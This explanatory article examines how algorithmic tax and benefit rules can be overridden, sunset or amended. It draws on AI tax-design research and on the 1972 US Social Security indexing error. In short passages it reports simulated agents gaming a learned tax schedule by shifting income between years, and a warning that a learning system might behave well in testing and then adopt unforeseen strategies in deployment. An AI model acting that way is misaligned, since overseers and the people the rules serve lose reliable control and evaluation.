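# Override, sunset and amendment mechanisms for algorithmic economic rules

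## What an algorithmic economic rule is and the ways to correct one

An algorithmic economic rule is a formula or computer program that sets a tax, benefit, price or quota from data, without anyone making a new decision each time. For example, the United States adjusts its income tax brackets and Social Security pensions for inflation by formula, and since 1970 the Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance in any state where unemployment passes set thresholds. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, calls the inflation adjustment "indexing" and the unemployment threshold a "trigger", a measured value that switches a provision on or off. According to Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, programmes with indexing provisions made up more than a third of the US federal budget at the time.

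The alternative to an algorithmic rule is discretion, where an official or a legislature decides each case or sets each year's figure. Property tax can be assessed either way. Justine Knebelmann, Victor Pouliquen and Bassirou Sarr ran an experiment in Senegal's capital to learn how replacing officials' judgement with an algorithm affects the tax's accuracy, fairness and public acceptance (abstract reproduced in Speck, 2026, *IFS Working Paper*).

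Override, sunset and amendment mechanisms let a government stop, end or change an automatic rule that proves wrong after adoption. A rule can go wrong in several places, and which mechanism will help depends on where the fault is.

### The parts of a rule

Take an invented benefit. A government wants to support households that earn little. It pays each household 300 a month, less 0.4 for every 1 of monthly earnings above 1,000, and never less than zero:

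benefit = max(0, 300 − 0.4 × max(0, earnings − 1,000))

Here "max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets. A household that earns 900 receives 300, one that earns 1,200 receives 220, and one that earns 1,750 or more receives nothing. Each January the government raises or lowers the 300 in line with consumer prices.

The objective is to support low earners. The formula is the structure of the calculation, and the parameters are the numbers in it (300, 0.4 and 1,000). The input data are each household's earnings and the price index. The code carries out the calculation. Modelling software makes similar distinctions. PolicyEngine's *Tax-benefit systems*, the documentation for one package, defines a country's system as its logic, parameters and entities (such as persons), and treats the input data as separate.

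The objective can be wrong even when the rest of the rule works. Suppose the ministry measures success by the number of households at or above a poverty line of 1,200. With 700 to spend, it can lift either one household from 500 to the line or seven households from 1,100. A designer who maximizes that number pays the seven households and gives the poorest one nothing.

A fault in the formula is a fault in its structure. The invented benefit has no term for household size, so a single adult and a couple with three children both receive 220 on earnings of 1,200. No choice of values for the three parameters can give these households different amounts on the same earnings.

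Parameters usually go wrong because they are not updated when conditions change. If prices and wages both rise by 10 percent, the 300 becomes 330, but the threshold stays at 1,000 because the law does not index it. The household on 1,200 now earns 1,320, which buys what 1,200 bought before, but its benefit falls to 202. If the threshold had also been indexed, the benefit would have been 242. Kamin calls this policy drift, meaning that a policy stays in place while changing conditions justify an update. He rejects the view that leaving the number alone is cautious, since a fixed sum of money is itself a changing policy during inflation.

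Input data can be misleading even when every entry is correct. A worker who is paid 900 every four weeks has thirteen paydays a year, so one month has two, and the tax office records 1,800 for it. The worker's benefit for that month drops from 300 to zero, although their rate of pay has not changed.

OpenFisca's *Legislation evolutions*, a tutorial for a software package that expresses taxes and benefits as code, contains a real example of a coding fault. It describes a 30 percent tax that exempts the first 1,000 of monthly salary, but its sample line takes the smaller of "salary minus 1,000" and zero instead of the larger. As a result, a person who earns 3,000 owes nothing instead of 600, and a person who earns 600 owes minus 120. The same mistake in the invented benefit would pay 300 to a household that earns 5,000 and 340 to a household that earns 900.

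Translating law into code can introduce errors. According to the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026), authorities, service providers and vendors mostly do this translation separately for each system, while the legal text remains binding. Two translations of the same law can therefore differ. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for statutes and uses it to code the whole French family benefits computation, which is based on 27 articles of the Social Security Code. The researchers found a discrepancy between their program and the existing OpenFisca version.

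Sometimes the programmer has to settle a point of law. French housing benefits depend on comparing a claimant's age with a fixed age, and someone born on 29 February has no birthday in most years. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how the Catala software halts with an error when a date needs rounding, unless the programmer has written in a rounding rule. That rule should have a legal justification. Older systems may give no such warning. France computes its income tax with a program written in a custom language from 1990, which *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes as fragile, hard to maintain and possibly faulty.

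All of these are systemic errors: the fault lies in the rule, so it recurs in every case of the same kind.

### The default and the means of correction

The default is whether a rule continues, lapses or changes if nobody acts. It matters because passing a law is harder than not passing one, and Kamin bases much of his argument on this point. In 1983 Congress repaired Social Security's finances, relying on projections that the system would be solvent for at least 75 years. The projections turned out to be too optimistic, and by 2016 the programme's trustees expected its fund to run out in 2034. Congress had not responded, so the 1983 rules stayed in force.

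Software has a narrower kind of default. OpenFisca's *Variables and formulas* explains that the program returns a preset value when an input is missing or no formula is in force for the relevant date. If the preset value for earnings is zero, a household whose payroll record is missing receives the full 300.

The mechanisms for correcting a rule differ in who must act, in the default and in how far the correction reaches.

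| Mechanism | Definition | Who acts | If nobody acts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | A lasting change to the rule itself | The legislature, or a ministry with power over the parameters | The rule continues | The whole rule |
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it (re-authorisation) | The legislature | The rule lapses | The whole rule |
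| Escape clause | A provision, written in advance, that suspends the rule under stated conditions | The body that declares the conditions met; with an automatic trigger, nobody | The rule continues, unless a trigger suspends it | The whole rule or a stated part, for a time |
| Override | A decision to set aside what the rule prescribes in one instance, leaving the rule in place | The legislature or a minister | The rule's result stands | One instance, such as one year's adjustment |
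| Human veto point | A step at which a named person or body can block the rule's output, before or after it takes effect | That person or body | The output goes through or waits, depending on the design | One output |
| Appeal | A request to review the result in one person's case | The person affected, then a tribunal or office | The result stands | One case |
| Evaluation | Measurement, after adoption, of the rule's effects; a distributional evaluation measures which groups gained and lost | Analysts | The rule continues and its effects stay unmeasured | The whole rule, but it alters nothing by itself |
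| Pilot | A trial on a limited group or for a limited time, before general adoption | The government | Usually, the trial ends and the general rule never starts | The whole rule, before most people meet it |

An amendment can change a number in a rule or the rule's formula. Raising the threshold in the invented benefit from 1,000 to 1,100 only requires a programmer to add one dated value to a parameter file. Taking account of household size requires a new formula, and the ministry has to collect data on who lives with whom. OpenFisca calls the first change a parametric reform and the second a structural reform.

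A sunset clause ends a rule unless the legislature renews it, so inaction ends the rule instead of preserving it. If the benefit expires on 31 December and the legislature deadlocks, the household on 900 loses its benefit of 300 in January, though nobody has judged the benefit a mistake. Kamin classes most expiry dates as "loud alarms", which deliberately put the law into an undesirable state so that Congress has to revisit it. The risk is that Congress may fail to act, leaving the law in that state. A soft alarm only requires someone to report that conditions have changed.

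An escape clause covers only emergencies that its drafters foresaw. Suppose the law suspends the deduction for earnings whenever unemployment has stood above 10 percent for three months. A household earning 1,500 then receives 300 instead of 100, and the deduction resumes automatically when unemployment falls. Other escape clauses apply only on request. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models a spender who may choose freely up to a limit and may exceed it only after a costly audit has established how great the need is.

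Overriding a formula for one year leaves open which amount the next adjustment should start from. For example, prices fall by 2 percent, the formula cuts a payment from 300 to 294, and the legislature votes to pay 300 that year anyway. Next January prices rise by 3 percent. If the ministry applies the rise to the 300 it paid, households receive 309, and the one-year decision becomes a permanent increase. If it goes back to the formula's 294, they receive about 303. If the legislature keeps overriding cuts without settling this point, the gap between what the formula prescribes and what people receive widens.

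A veto stops an output but doesn't replace it. Suppose the statistics office publishes inflation of 30 percent instead of 3.0, and the formula raises the benefit to 390. An official who must sign the new figure can refuse, but somebody still has to decide what households receive in January. The law must also specify whether the payment run waits for her or goes ahead if she doesn't respond, for example because she is on leave.

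An appeal helps only the person who brings it. Suppose 5,000 households are paid every four weeks, and each loses 300 in the month when it has two paydays. If 100 of them appeal and win, the other 4,900 remain out of pocket. All 5,000 lose the money again the next year, because the tribunal corrected individual results without changing the rule.

Evaluation and pilots supply knowledge, which somebody then has to turn into an amendment or a decision not to proceed. Simulation before adoption can show some of a change's effects. If the government raises the 300 to 350, a model can show that the benefit now reaches households earning up to 1,875 and can add up the cost. It cannot show whether some people will work fewer hours as a result. According to OpenFisca's guidance for users, the software computes only the mechanics of taxes and benefits and leaves out how people respond. A pilot does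 capture responses, but only while it runs. A trial from January to March would miss every double payday from April onwards and end before the first yearly price adjustment.

### Predictability against correction

Legislatures make rules automatic partly to prevent later interference. According to Kamin, automatic adjustment is fast and predictable because the change does not have to wait for a decision, litigation is unlikely to delay it, and households and firms can plan for it. The drawback is that a formula cannot respond to kinds of information its designers did not include. His example is new research on how strongly temperatures respond to carbon emissions, which no automatic adjustment of a carbon price could readily account for.

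Politicians also have their own reasons for indexing benefits. Without indexing, members of Congress can vote for popular benefit increases in election years and claim the credit. Weaver argues that they often gave this up because they cared more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions, and indexing tends to keep those decisions off the agenda.

Every mechanism in the table lets somebody change the decision, or at least its result. A household that can count on 300 a month for ten years can sign a lease, but the promise is less useful if a minister may set aside the figure each January. The government then loses what economists call commitment, the ability of a rule-maker to bind itself not to change a rule later. Halac and Yared describe when commitment conflicts with flexibility. In their model, society leaves spending to a government that knows current needs better but tends to spend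 too much now. If the government had no such bias, society could let it decide freely. If society could observe the needs itself, it could write a complete plan in advance and hold the government to it. When the government is biased and society cannot observe the needs, society can adopt neither solution in full.

A rule-maker may try to combine credibility with flexibility. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* analyses a policy-maker who appoints a central banker stricter on inflation than itself but can dismiss the banker at a cost. Because dismissal is costly, the threat of it forces the banker to give way only in extreme circumstances.

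An automatic rule is only a partial commitment. Kamin notes that a legislature can switch off an automatic mechanism by the same kind of vote that created it, unless special procedures protect it. Brookings' *The Perils of Automatic Budgeting* blames this for the repeated disappointments of automatic budget rules in Washington, where later representatives felt no duty to respect earlier decisions. Keeping a rule open to revision has a further drawback, because people who expect it to change may alter their behaviour in advance.

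### Why the evidence comes from formulas that people wrote

No full tax or benefit schedule designed by an AI system is known to be in force as of October 2026. The published designs run in simulations. In *TaxAgent* (2025), for example, a language model adjusts tax rates for simulated taxpayers. Only formulas written by people have the years of real payments, complaints, and legislative action or inaction needed to study how such rules are corrected.

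Much of it should carry over. Once a schedule is law, a double payday does the same damage whoever or whatever chose the 0.4. But the people who negotiated a formula can often explain why the threshold is 1,000 and not 900, which helps anyone who later amends it. A schedule that an optimiser selected from millions of candidates may come with a score but no reasons, so nobody can tell what else will shift when a legislature changes one number. The choice of objective also matters more with an optimiser. A human drafter told to maximise the number of households above 1,200 would probably balk at giving the poorest nothing, but an objective based only on that count doesn't rule it out. However, a ministry that spots the mistake could correct the objective and run the optimiser again, which may be quicker than reopening a political bargain.

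A harder case is an AI system that keeps adjusting a rule after adoption. The rule's parameters would change without an amendment, and the results of a pilot or evaluation may apply to a version no longer in force. Tshilidzi Marwala warns in *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, an August 2026 United Nations University essay, that a learning system might perform flawlessly in testing and then adopt unforeseen strategies in deployment. He would require a stress test before any automated market mechanism operates at national or continental scale, and a named regulator with the power to pull it back. His examples of trouble come from pricing and trading algorithms, and he describes no tax or benefit rule that failed in this way.

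## AI systems that design taxes and sharing rules

The best-known AI designs for taxes come from a project that the software company Salesforce began in 2020. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead had an AI system design rules for sharing money within a group, then let people vote on the results. All of this work uses games and simulated economies, but how a system arrives at its rule already affects how anyone could correct that rule later.

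### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small game world in which simulated workers collect wood and stone, sell them to one another and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) revised the method and the tests in a second paper with the same title.

A game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a program called the planner sets a marginal tax rate (the rate on each extra coin) for each of seven fixed income brackets. All workers face the same rates, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares. The planner has data on incomes and trades but not on skills.

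Workers and planner both learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. A worker's score is its utility:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins the worker has, L is the labour it has done, and η sets how quickly the value of an extra coin falls as the worker gets more. The planner is scored on social welfare, which the researchers measured in two ways. One averages the workers' utilities, giving more weight to those with low incomes. The other multiplies equality by productivity, where productivity is total income and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Under the second measure, an economy with equality of 0.5 and income of 1,000 scores 500, and one with equality of 0.6 and income of 900 scores 540, so the planner would accept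 the loss of income.

Training is difficult because the workers' best behavior depends on the taxes, the best taxes depend on the workers' behavior, and both keep changing. In the 2020 version, the workers first learned to play without taxes. The researchers then introduced taxes and slowly raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 percent. They also rewarded the planner for varying its rates, so that the workers met many schedules and learned to respond to each. The planner gradually settled on rates that had produced high welfare after the workers adjusted.

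The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight that the welfare measure gives to people earning more than z. α describes how densely incomes cluster around z compared with the number of people above it. e is the elasticity of income, which is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep of each extra coin rises by 1 percent. If people respond strongly to taxes, the formula gives a low rate.

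In a simple economy where each of 100 workers makes a single decision, the planner learned almost the same tax schedule as the Saez formula gives. It did better than the formula in the game world. In the 2020 paper, the product of equality and productivity was 16 percent higher than under Saez taxes. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues reported a gain of about 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten, while the gains in weighted utility were 8 and 2 percent. Both gains were smaller with ten workers, which is still a small economy.

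The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the game, only the most skilled worker earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rose, this worker bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income. Amending one bracket may therefore harm people whose incomes never reach it. The interaction also distorts estimates of elasticity. A standard regression on the game's data gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3. With invented values of 0.4 for G and 2 for α, an elasticity of 0.87 implies a tax rate of 26 percent, while an elasticity of 3 implies 9 percent.

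The workers also learned to game the tax. High earners alternated between years of high and low income, which lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent on anything above. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70. Zheng and colleagues saw this behaviour under both the Saez taxes and the planner's own. It did not appear in the 2021 tests under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. Although the gaming reduced revenue, the planner still achieved higher welfare than the alternatives.

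In 2020 the researchers also tried one learned schedule on people, in two batches of fewer than 60 paid online participants each. It did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, and better than every alternative on weighted welfare. The researchers had made the test easier by removing trading from the game, cutting the bracket limits to a third and picking a single fixed schedule that had done well in simulation, so the participants never faced a planner that revised its rates each year. They discarded 14 of 125 games in which total income was very low. They had evidence of connection faults, but a bad tax can also cause low income.

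In their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design* (2025), Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues call the results with people "somewhat equivocal". They also doubt that voters would accept the simulated schedule, which taxed every income level at more than 50 percent and some lower incomes at up to 80 percent.

### Democratic AI

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, DeepMind researchers Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained their system to win votes rather than to maximize a welfare formula. In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a sharing rule divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins. The other three all receive the same amount, which ranges from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group.

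Three familiar principles served as rivals. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules divide it as follows:

| Sharing rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
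| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and contributions declined over the rounds. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example finishes the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiments, rich players' contributions did not rise under this rule.

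To find a better rule, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to imitate their play and votes. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the result on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

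New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The learned rule won 66.2 percent of votes against strict egalitarian sharing, 60.8 percent against libertarian sharing and 54.5 percent against liberal egalitarian sharing. Its lead over liberal egalitarian sharing came from the more equal groups. It won 64.5 percent of votes when everyone started with 10 coins, but 47.4 percent in the most unequal groups, which was not statistically different from a tie. On this evidence, a society with large differences in wealth would have little reason to prefer the learned rule to the simpler liberal egalitarian one.

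Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 new players who then tried both, 63.3 percent preferred the learned rule. The comparison covered only one level of inequality, and the referees had much less practice than the AI system.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a second rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, instead of on imitations of people. When starting wealth was unequal, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who held a majority of the votes. In response, real rich players quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2 percent of participants preferred the rule trained on human data. The two rules did about equally well when everyone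 started with the same amount, so testing only equal groups before adoption would have missed the fault.

### Language models as designers

In 2025 researchers began to use language models as planners. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers with written life stories and incomes based on US census data. An entrepreneur, for example, might be dissatisfied with high taxes and a teacher content with them. The same small language model, with 8 billion parameters, played both the workers and the planner. After each simulated tax year, the planner could raise or lower each bracket's rate by at most 20 percentage points.

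According to the paper's abstract, the planner achieved higher welfare than Saez taxes, but in the detailed results it fell 10 to 35 percent short of the Saez optimum. In the test with seven brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over the current US rates, compared with 114 percent for the best schedule the researchers found by adjusting rates around it. No people took part, so the size of these gains depends on how well a small language model imitates a taxpayer.

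When the planner revised the rates every 8 steps, welfare reached 62 percent of the optimum, because workers had too little time to adjust before the next change. With 128 steps between revisions it reached 90 percent, and waiting longer brought no further gain. If people adjust as slowly relative to a government's schedule for revising rates, a planner that revises them too often will learn from behaviour that has not yet settled.

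The system in *TaxAgent* set tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months, again with a language model in both roles. Its results were similar to those under the Saez and US schedules for the first 40 months, so a three-year trial would have found no benefit. It later scored higher than both on equality times productivity. That measure does not include inflation, which was about 8 percent, higher than under the Saez taxes.

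*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (June 2026) also studies sharing rules. Its players share resources with their neighbours in a network, and what they receive now limits what they can contribute later. The researchers trained a redistribution policy and then added a step, condensing it into two simpler rules that could be easier to correct. The rule for uneven networks protects players with few connections from falling into poverty, rewards those with a moderate number of connections for contributing, and redistributes resources away from the best-connected. A legislature could debate and amend such a rule clause by clause.

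### Changing a rule that a system has learned

A programmer can change the invented benefit's threshold by itself, but most learned schedules have no such separate setting. In the AI Economist, one neural network sets all seven rates. An official could override one of them for a year, but the network would set it again the following year. A lasting change requires retraining the network, which may change every rate at once. In the 2021 tests, the learned schedule changed with the number of workers and even with which workers started near the resources. Zheng and colleagues concede that they cannot explain these schedules intuitively, although they regard the differences as evidence that the method adapts well.

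A legislature could instead fix the objective in law and let the system derive the rates from it. The rates would then change by default, and an amendment would mean rewriting the definition of welfare. Errors in that definition would be hard to notice, because the policy would score well on any evaluation that used the same measure. The choice of objective also affects which tax looks best. In the game world, the Saez taxes always beat the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often won on equality times productivity. The language model in *TaxAgent* could also shift the balance between equality and productivity without any decision by a legislature. It gave up some equality when productivity fell sharply and restored it when production recovered.

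The other difficulty is behaviour that the simulation leaves out. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI Economist's results hold only if people do not respond in ways the simulation leaves out. Simulated workers could shift income between years, but they could not set up a company abroad. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, criticise such models for excluding clever non-compliance. Their own prototype encodes some corporate tax laws as logical rules and searches for the sequences of steps, such as opening a subsidiary or licensing a patent, that leave a multinational with the most profit after tax. The most profitable plans relied on two Dutch provisions from a well-known avoidance scheme. Finding a known loophole is a modest test, but a ministry could run a similar search on a new tax schedule before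 adopting it. Taxpayers may also change their behaviour to influence the next round of training.

### Human approval and government use

None of these researchers recommends putting a learned schedule straight into law. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues called their results "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy" and asked that any future policy built on such simulations use code that outsiders can inspect. The Salesforce team next applied the project to pandemic policy in *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, where it warned that a simulation's apparent precision could lead officials to adopt its output without outside checks. The team required people who wanted the code to state their purpose and accept a code of conduct, and it published a card describing the simulation's data and limits. These measures restrict access to the tool and inform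 its users, but they would not help a government withdraw a bad rule.

Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep control of implementation. They also acknowledge that a system trained to win majority votes may neglect minorities, and suggest building protections into its objective. Their principle leaves open whether representatives would approve a rule once or approve every retrained version. Approving every version would give them regular chances to veto changes, but they could use these well only if they understood what had changed. The DeepMind team made that easier by giving its designer no memory of earlier rounds, so a simple chart can display the whole rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that there may be a fundamental trade-off between the power of such systems and how easily people can interpret them.

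Karten and colleagues come closest to building correction into the simulation. In one version, workers vote at the end of each year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year and each new one reset the tax schedule, so welfare jumped under good planners and declined under poor ones. Voting also failed to protect the minority in a society of three, where two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off.

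Governments have shown more interest in using AI to write rules than in letting it choose tax rates. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for AI-assisted lawmaking, and in 2026 news reports described the US Department of Transportation using AI to draft rules. An announcement or a draft has no legal force. In the United States, an agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before officials adopt it, so several people could stop an AI-drafted rule before it took effect. The evidence on whether reviewers in that position catch errors comes from markets where officials could veto an algorithm's prices.

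## The 1972 Social Security indexing error and its repair

In June 1972, the US Congress adopted a formula that raised Social Security pensions automatically with prices. Members could read the whole formula, but they missed a serious error in it. When inflation was high, it gave each new group of retirees a larger share of their former pay than the group before. Congress replaced the formula in December 1977, but the way it moved people to the new one caused a dispute that lasted into the 1990s.

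### From one-off increases to an automatic rule

Social Security is the federal pension system, which workers and employers finance through a tax on wages. Before 1972, a table in the law set the monthly benefit for each level of average past wages, and benefits changed only when Congress voted to change them. *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, by Kelley and Humphreys, lists eight such increases between 1950 and 1971, ranging from 7 to 77 percent. Both had worked for the congressional committees that handled Social Security.

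Congress could afford these increases because the system's actuaries assumed that wages would never rise. Whenever wages did rise, the tax brought in more than forecast, and Congress spent the surplus on higher benefits. An automatic link to prices appealed to retirees, who lost purchasing power while they waited for a vote, and to people who worried that Congress was too generous. Four increases between 1965 and 1971 raised benefits by 53 percent while prices rose by 37 percent, according to the Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue, which Congress created in 1992 to examine the later dispute.

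In 1971 an official advisory council recommended that the actuaries start assuming that wages would rise. *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* (Robinson, 2023) explains that this change produced a large projected surplus, because the new forecasts included the extra tax from higher wages but no future benefit increases. Congress used the surplus for an immediate 20 percent increase in benefits, with automatic increases to follow. Senator Frank Church proposed both on 28 June 1972 as an amendment to a debt-limit bill that had to become law within days. The President signed it on 1 July. The committees that normally examined Social Security bills had considered neither the 20 percent increase nor the new forecasting method.

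*Public Law 92-336* (1972) required the responsible cabinet secretary to raise every benefit in the table by the rise in consumer prices since the last increase, once that rise reached at least 3 percent. The new table then became law without a vote. Congress kept a form of override, because legislating a general increase in any year cancelled that year's automatic one. The secretary also had to alert two committees when prices had risen by 2.5 percent and estimate the cost of each increase. However, nobody had to report the ratio of new retirees' benefits to their former pay, which is where the error appeared.

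### How the formula counted inflation twice

A retiree's pension is based on wages that no longer change, so if prices and the benefit table both rise by 5 percent, the pension also rises by 5 percent. For people still working, inflation usually raises wages too. This moves them to a higher line of the table, where the automatic increase has already raised the benefit. The Social Security Administration's *Consultant Panel on Social Security (1976)*, an introduction to an expert report on the problem, calls this a "double-indexing error".

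Raising every benefit in the table had the same effect as raising the percentages in a formula. Take a simplified formula that pays 100 percent of the first 125 of a worker's monthly wage and 20 percent of the rest, with both percentages rising in line with prices:

benefit = P × (125 + 0.2 × (W − 125))

W is the monthly wage and P is the price level, which starts at 1. A worker who earns 400 receives 180, so the replacement rate (the benefit as a share of earlier pay) is 45 percent. The next table shows the result for a similar worker who retires ten years later. Wages grow 2.25 percentage points faster than prices in both cases, so only inflation differs.

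| | At the start | After ten years of low inflation | After ten years of high inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in prices | | 2.75% | 8% |
| Yearly rise in wages | | 5% | 10.25% |
| Monthly wage | 400 | 652 | 1,061 |
| Percentages in the formula | 100 and 20 | 131 and 26 | 216 and 43 |
| Monthly benefit | 180 | 302 | 674 |
| Replacement rate | 45% | 46% | 64% |

The low-inflation result looks sound because two effects almost cancel out. As wages rise, a larger share of each wage falls into the 20 percent band, which lowers the replacement rate. Without the price adjustment, the rate would have dropped to 35 percent, but the adjustment brings it back to 46 percent. With high inflation, the adjustment more than doubles the rate from the 29 percent it would otherwise have fallen to.

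The real formula had more bands and averaged wages over about 20 years, but the low-inflation column uses the assumptions Congress relied on. Kelley and Humphreys report that in late 1972 the Senate Finance Committee expected wages to grow by 5 percent a year and prices by 2.75 percent. With these figures, according to Robinson, replacement rates stayed roughly constant. With other plausible figures, an average earner's rate could go from 42 percent in 1972 to anywhere between 37 and 79 percent in 2052. For someone earning half the average wage, the pension could reach 130 percent of the pay it replaced.

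Testing the formula with different inflation rates could therefore have exposed the fault before adoption. Congress had reason to do this because inflation had averaged about 5 percent over the previous five years. But experience also seemed to support the design. Congress had voted to raise the same table throughout the 1950s and 1960s, and replacement rates had stayed fairly steady because wages grew much faster than prices. The 1972 law kept that procedure but removed the vote, which had given Congress a regular chance to notice if benefits were growing too fast.

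### From the first warning to the repair

Inflation accelerated before the first automatic increase was due. Congress legislated two increases itself in 1973, the second of which was 11 percent for 1974. Even then, the Finance Committee put the long-range deficit at only 0.56 percent of taxable payroll, the total wages subject to Social Security tax. A deficit of 1 percent means the combined tax rate on employers and workers would have to rise by about one percentage point to cover the shortfall over the next 75 years.

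The first clear warning came at the end of May 1974, when the system's trustees reported a deficit of 2.98 percent. They attributed it mainly to new population forecasts, which showed fewer future workers to support each pensioner, rather than to the formula. The Senate asked for a second opinion from a panel of actuaries and economists under William Hsiao. In January 1975 the panel concluded that the deficit was about twice as large as the trustees had reported. It blamed population trends and the formula about equally, and wrote that the formula "responds irrationally to changes in the rate of inflation".

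Experts soon agreed that the formula had to change but disagreed about its replacement. In March 1975 a new advisory council proposed wage indexing, which keeps the percentages fixed and converts a worker's past wages to the general wage level around retirement. Prices affect the pension only afterwards. A second Hsiao panel, which reported in April 1976, preferred price indexing, which raises past wages in line with prices. Suppose a worker once earned 300 a month, and average wages have since tripled while prices have doubled. Wage indexing counts the old wage as 900, and price indexing counts it as 600.

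Either method would have removed the double counting, but they differed in what would happen by default when wages grew faster than prices. Wage indexing would keep new pensions in line with wages unless Congress intervened, while price indexing would maintain their purchasing power but let them shrink relative to pay unless Congress voted to raise them. The panel argued that price indexing would leave Congress in control of any real increase and able to share the money with people who had already retired. Price indexing was also much cheaper. Senator John Danforth wrote in 1977 that it would eliminate the long-range deficit, whereas wage indexing would only halve it. The argument for wage indexing was that each generation of workers could expect its pension to replace about the same share of its pay.

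Robinson, who works for the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns against budget deficits, criticises Congress for choosing wage indexing. He argues that the error helped supporters of wage indexing. Between 1973 and 1977, the projected cost of the existing law rose from less than 13 to more than 26 percent of taxable payroll. Because of the delay in replacing the faulty formula, a wage-indexed system costing 16 percent was judged against this higher figure and looked like a saving.

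President Ford's administration wanted more study first and did not send Congress a wage-indexing bill until June 1976. A House subcommittee worked on it until August, then stopped because too little time remained before the elections. President Carter announced his own version in May 1977. By then the actuaries put the deficit at 8.2 percent of payroll and expected the reserves to run out within five years. Most of the controversy was about taxes rather than the formula. The House passed the final bill by 189 votes to 163, and Carter signed it on 20 December 1977.

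The repair came almost 43 months after the trustees' warning and about 35 months after the first Hsiao panel identified the formula as a cause. It applied only to people who turned 62 in 1979 or later. In the meantime, the faulty rule stayed in force by default, and four automatic increases raised the benefit table by 30 percent.

Snee and Ross, two officials of the Social Security Administration, describe the new formula in *Social Security Amendments of 1977*. People who turned 62 in 1979 received 90 percent of the first $180 of their average indexed monthly earnings, 32 percent of earnings from there to $1,085, and 15 percent of anything above. A worker with average earnings of $1,000 received about $424. For later retirees, the percentages stay the same and the dollar limits rise with average wages. If wages double, the limits and the pension also double. The same method applied to the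 simplified formula gives a replacement rate of 45 percent whether inflation is low or high.

Congress also set the new benefits about 5 percent below the level expected for 1979, to reverse part of the unintended growth. The Notch Commission found that replacement rates for average earners stayed close to the target of 42 percent, whereas the old formula would have produced 70 percent by the end of the 1990s. The repair did not make the finances safe, because pensions already in payment still rose with prices while tax revenue depended on wages. When prices rose faster than wages around 1980, the reserves shrank again, and Congress had to pass the 1983 rescue.

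### The people caught between two formulas

People born before 1917 stayed on the old formula, even if they were still working. Their wages after 1978 counted towards a pension from a table that kept rising with prices. People born in 1917 or later had to use the new formula, but Congress gave those born from 1917 to 1921 a transition guarantee. The Social Security Administration calculated their pensions under both the new formula and the old table as it stood in December 1978, then paid the higher amount.

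The guarantee soon lost most of its value because it ignored wages earned after age 61 and any price increase between 1978 and the year the worker turned 62. A person born in 1917 who retired in 1979 received at least the full old benefit. By 1983, when people born in 1921 turned 62, the live table had risen by 50 percent, but the guarantee still used the frozen one. About 40 percent of retirees born in 1917 drew a pension based on the guarantee, compared with 2 percent of those born in 1921.

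The Notch Commission compared two average earners, one born on 31 December 1916 and the other on 2 January 1917. If both retired at 62, their pensions differed by about $7 a month, for reasons unrelated to the change of formula. If they worked until 65, the older one received $110 a month more, and at 70 the difference was $199. The "notch" is named after the dip in a chart of pensions by year of birth, where the amounts drop after 1916 and later climb again as wages grow.

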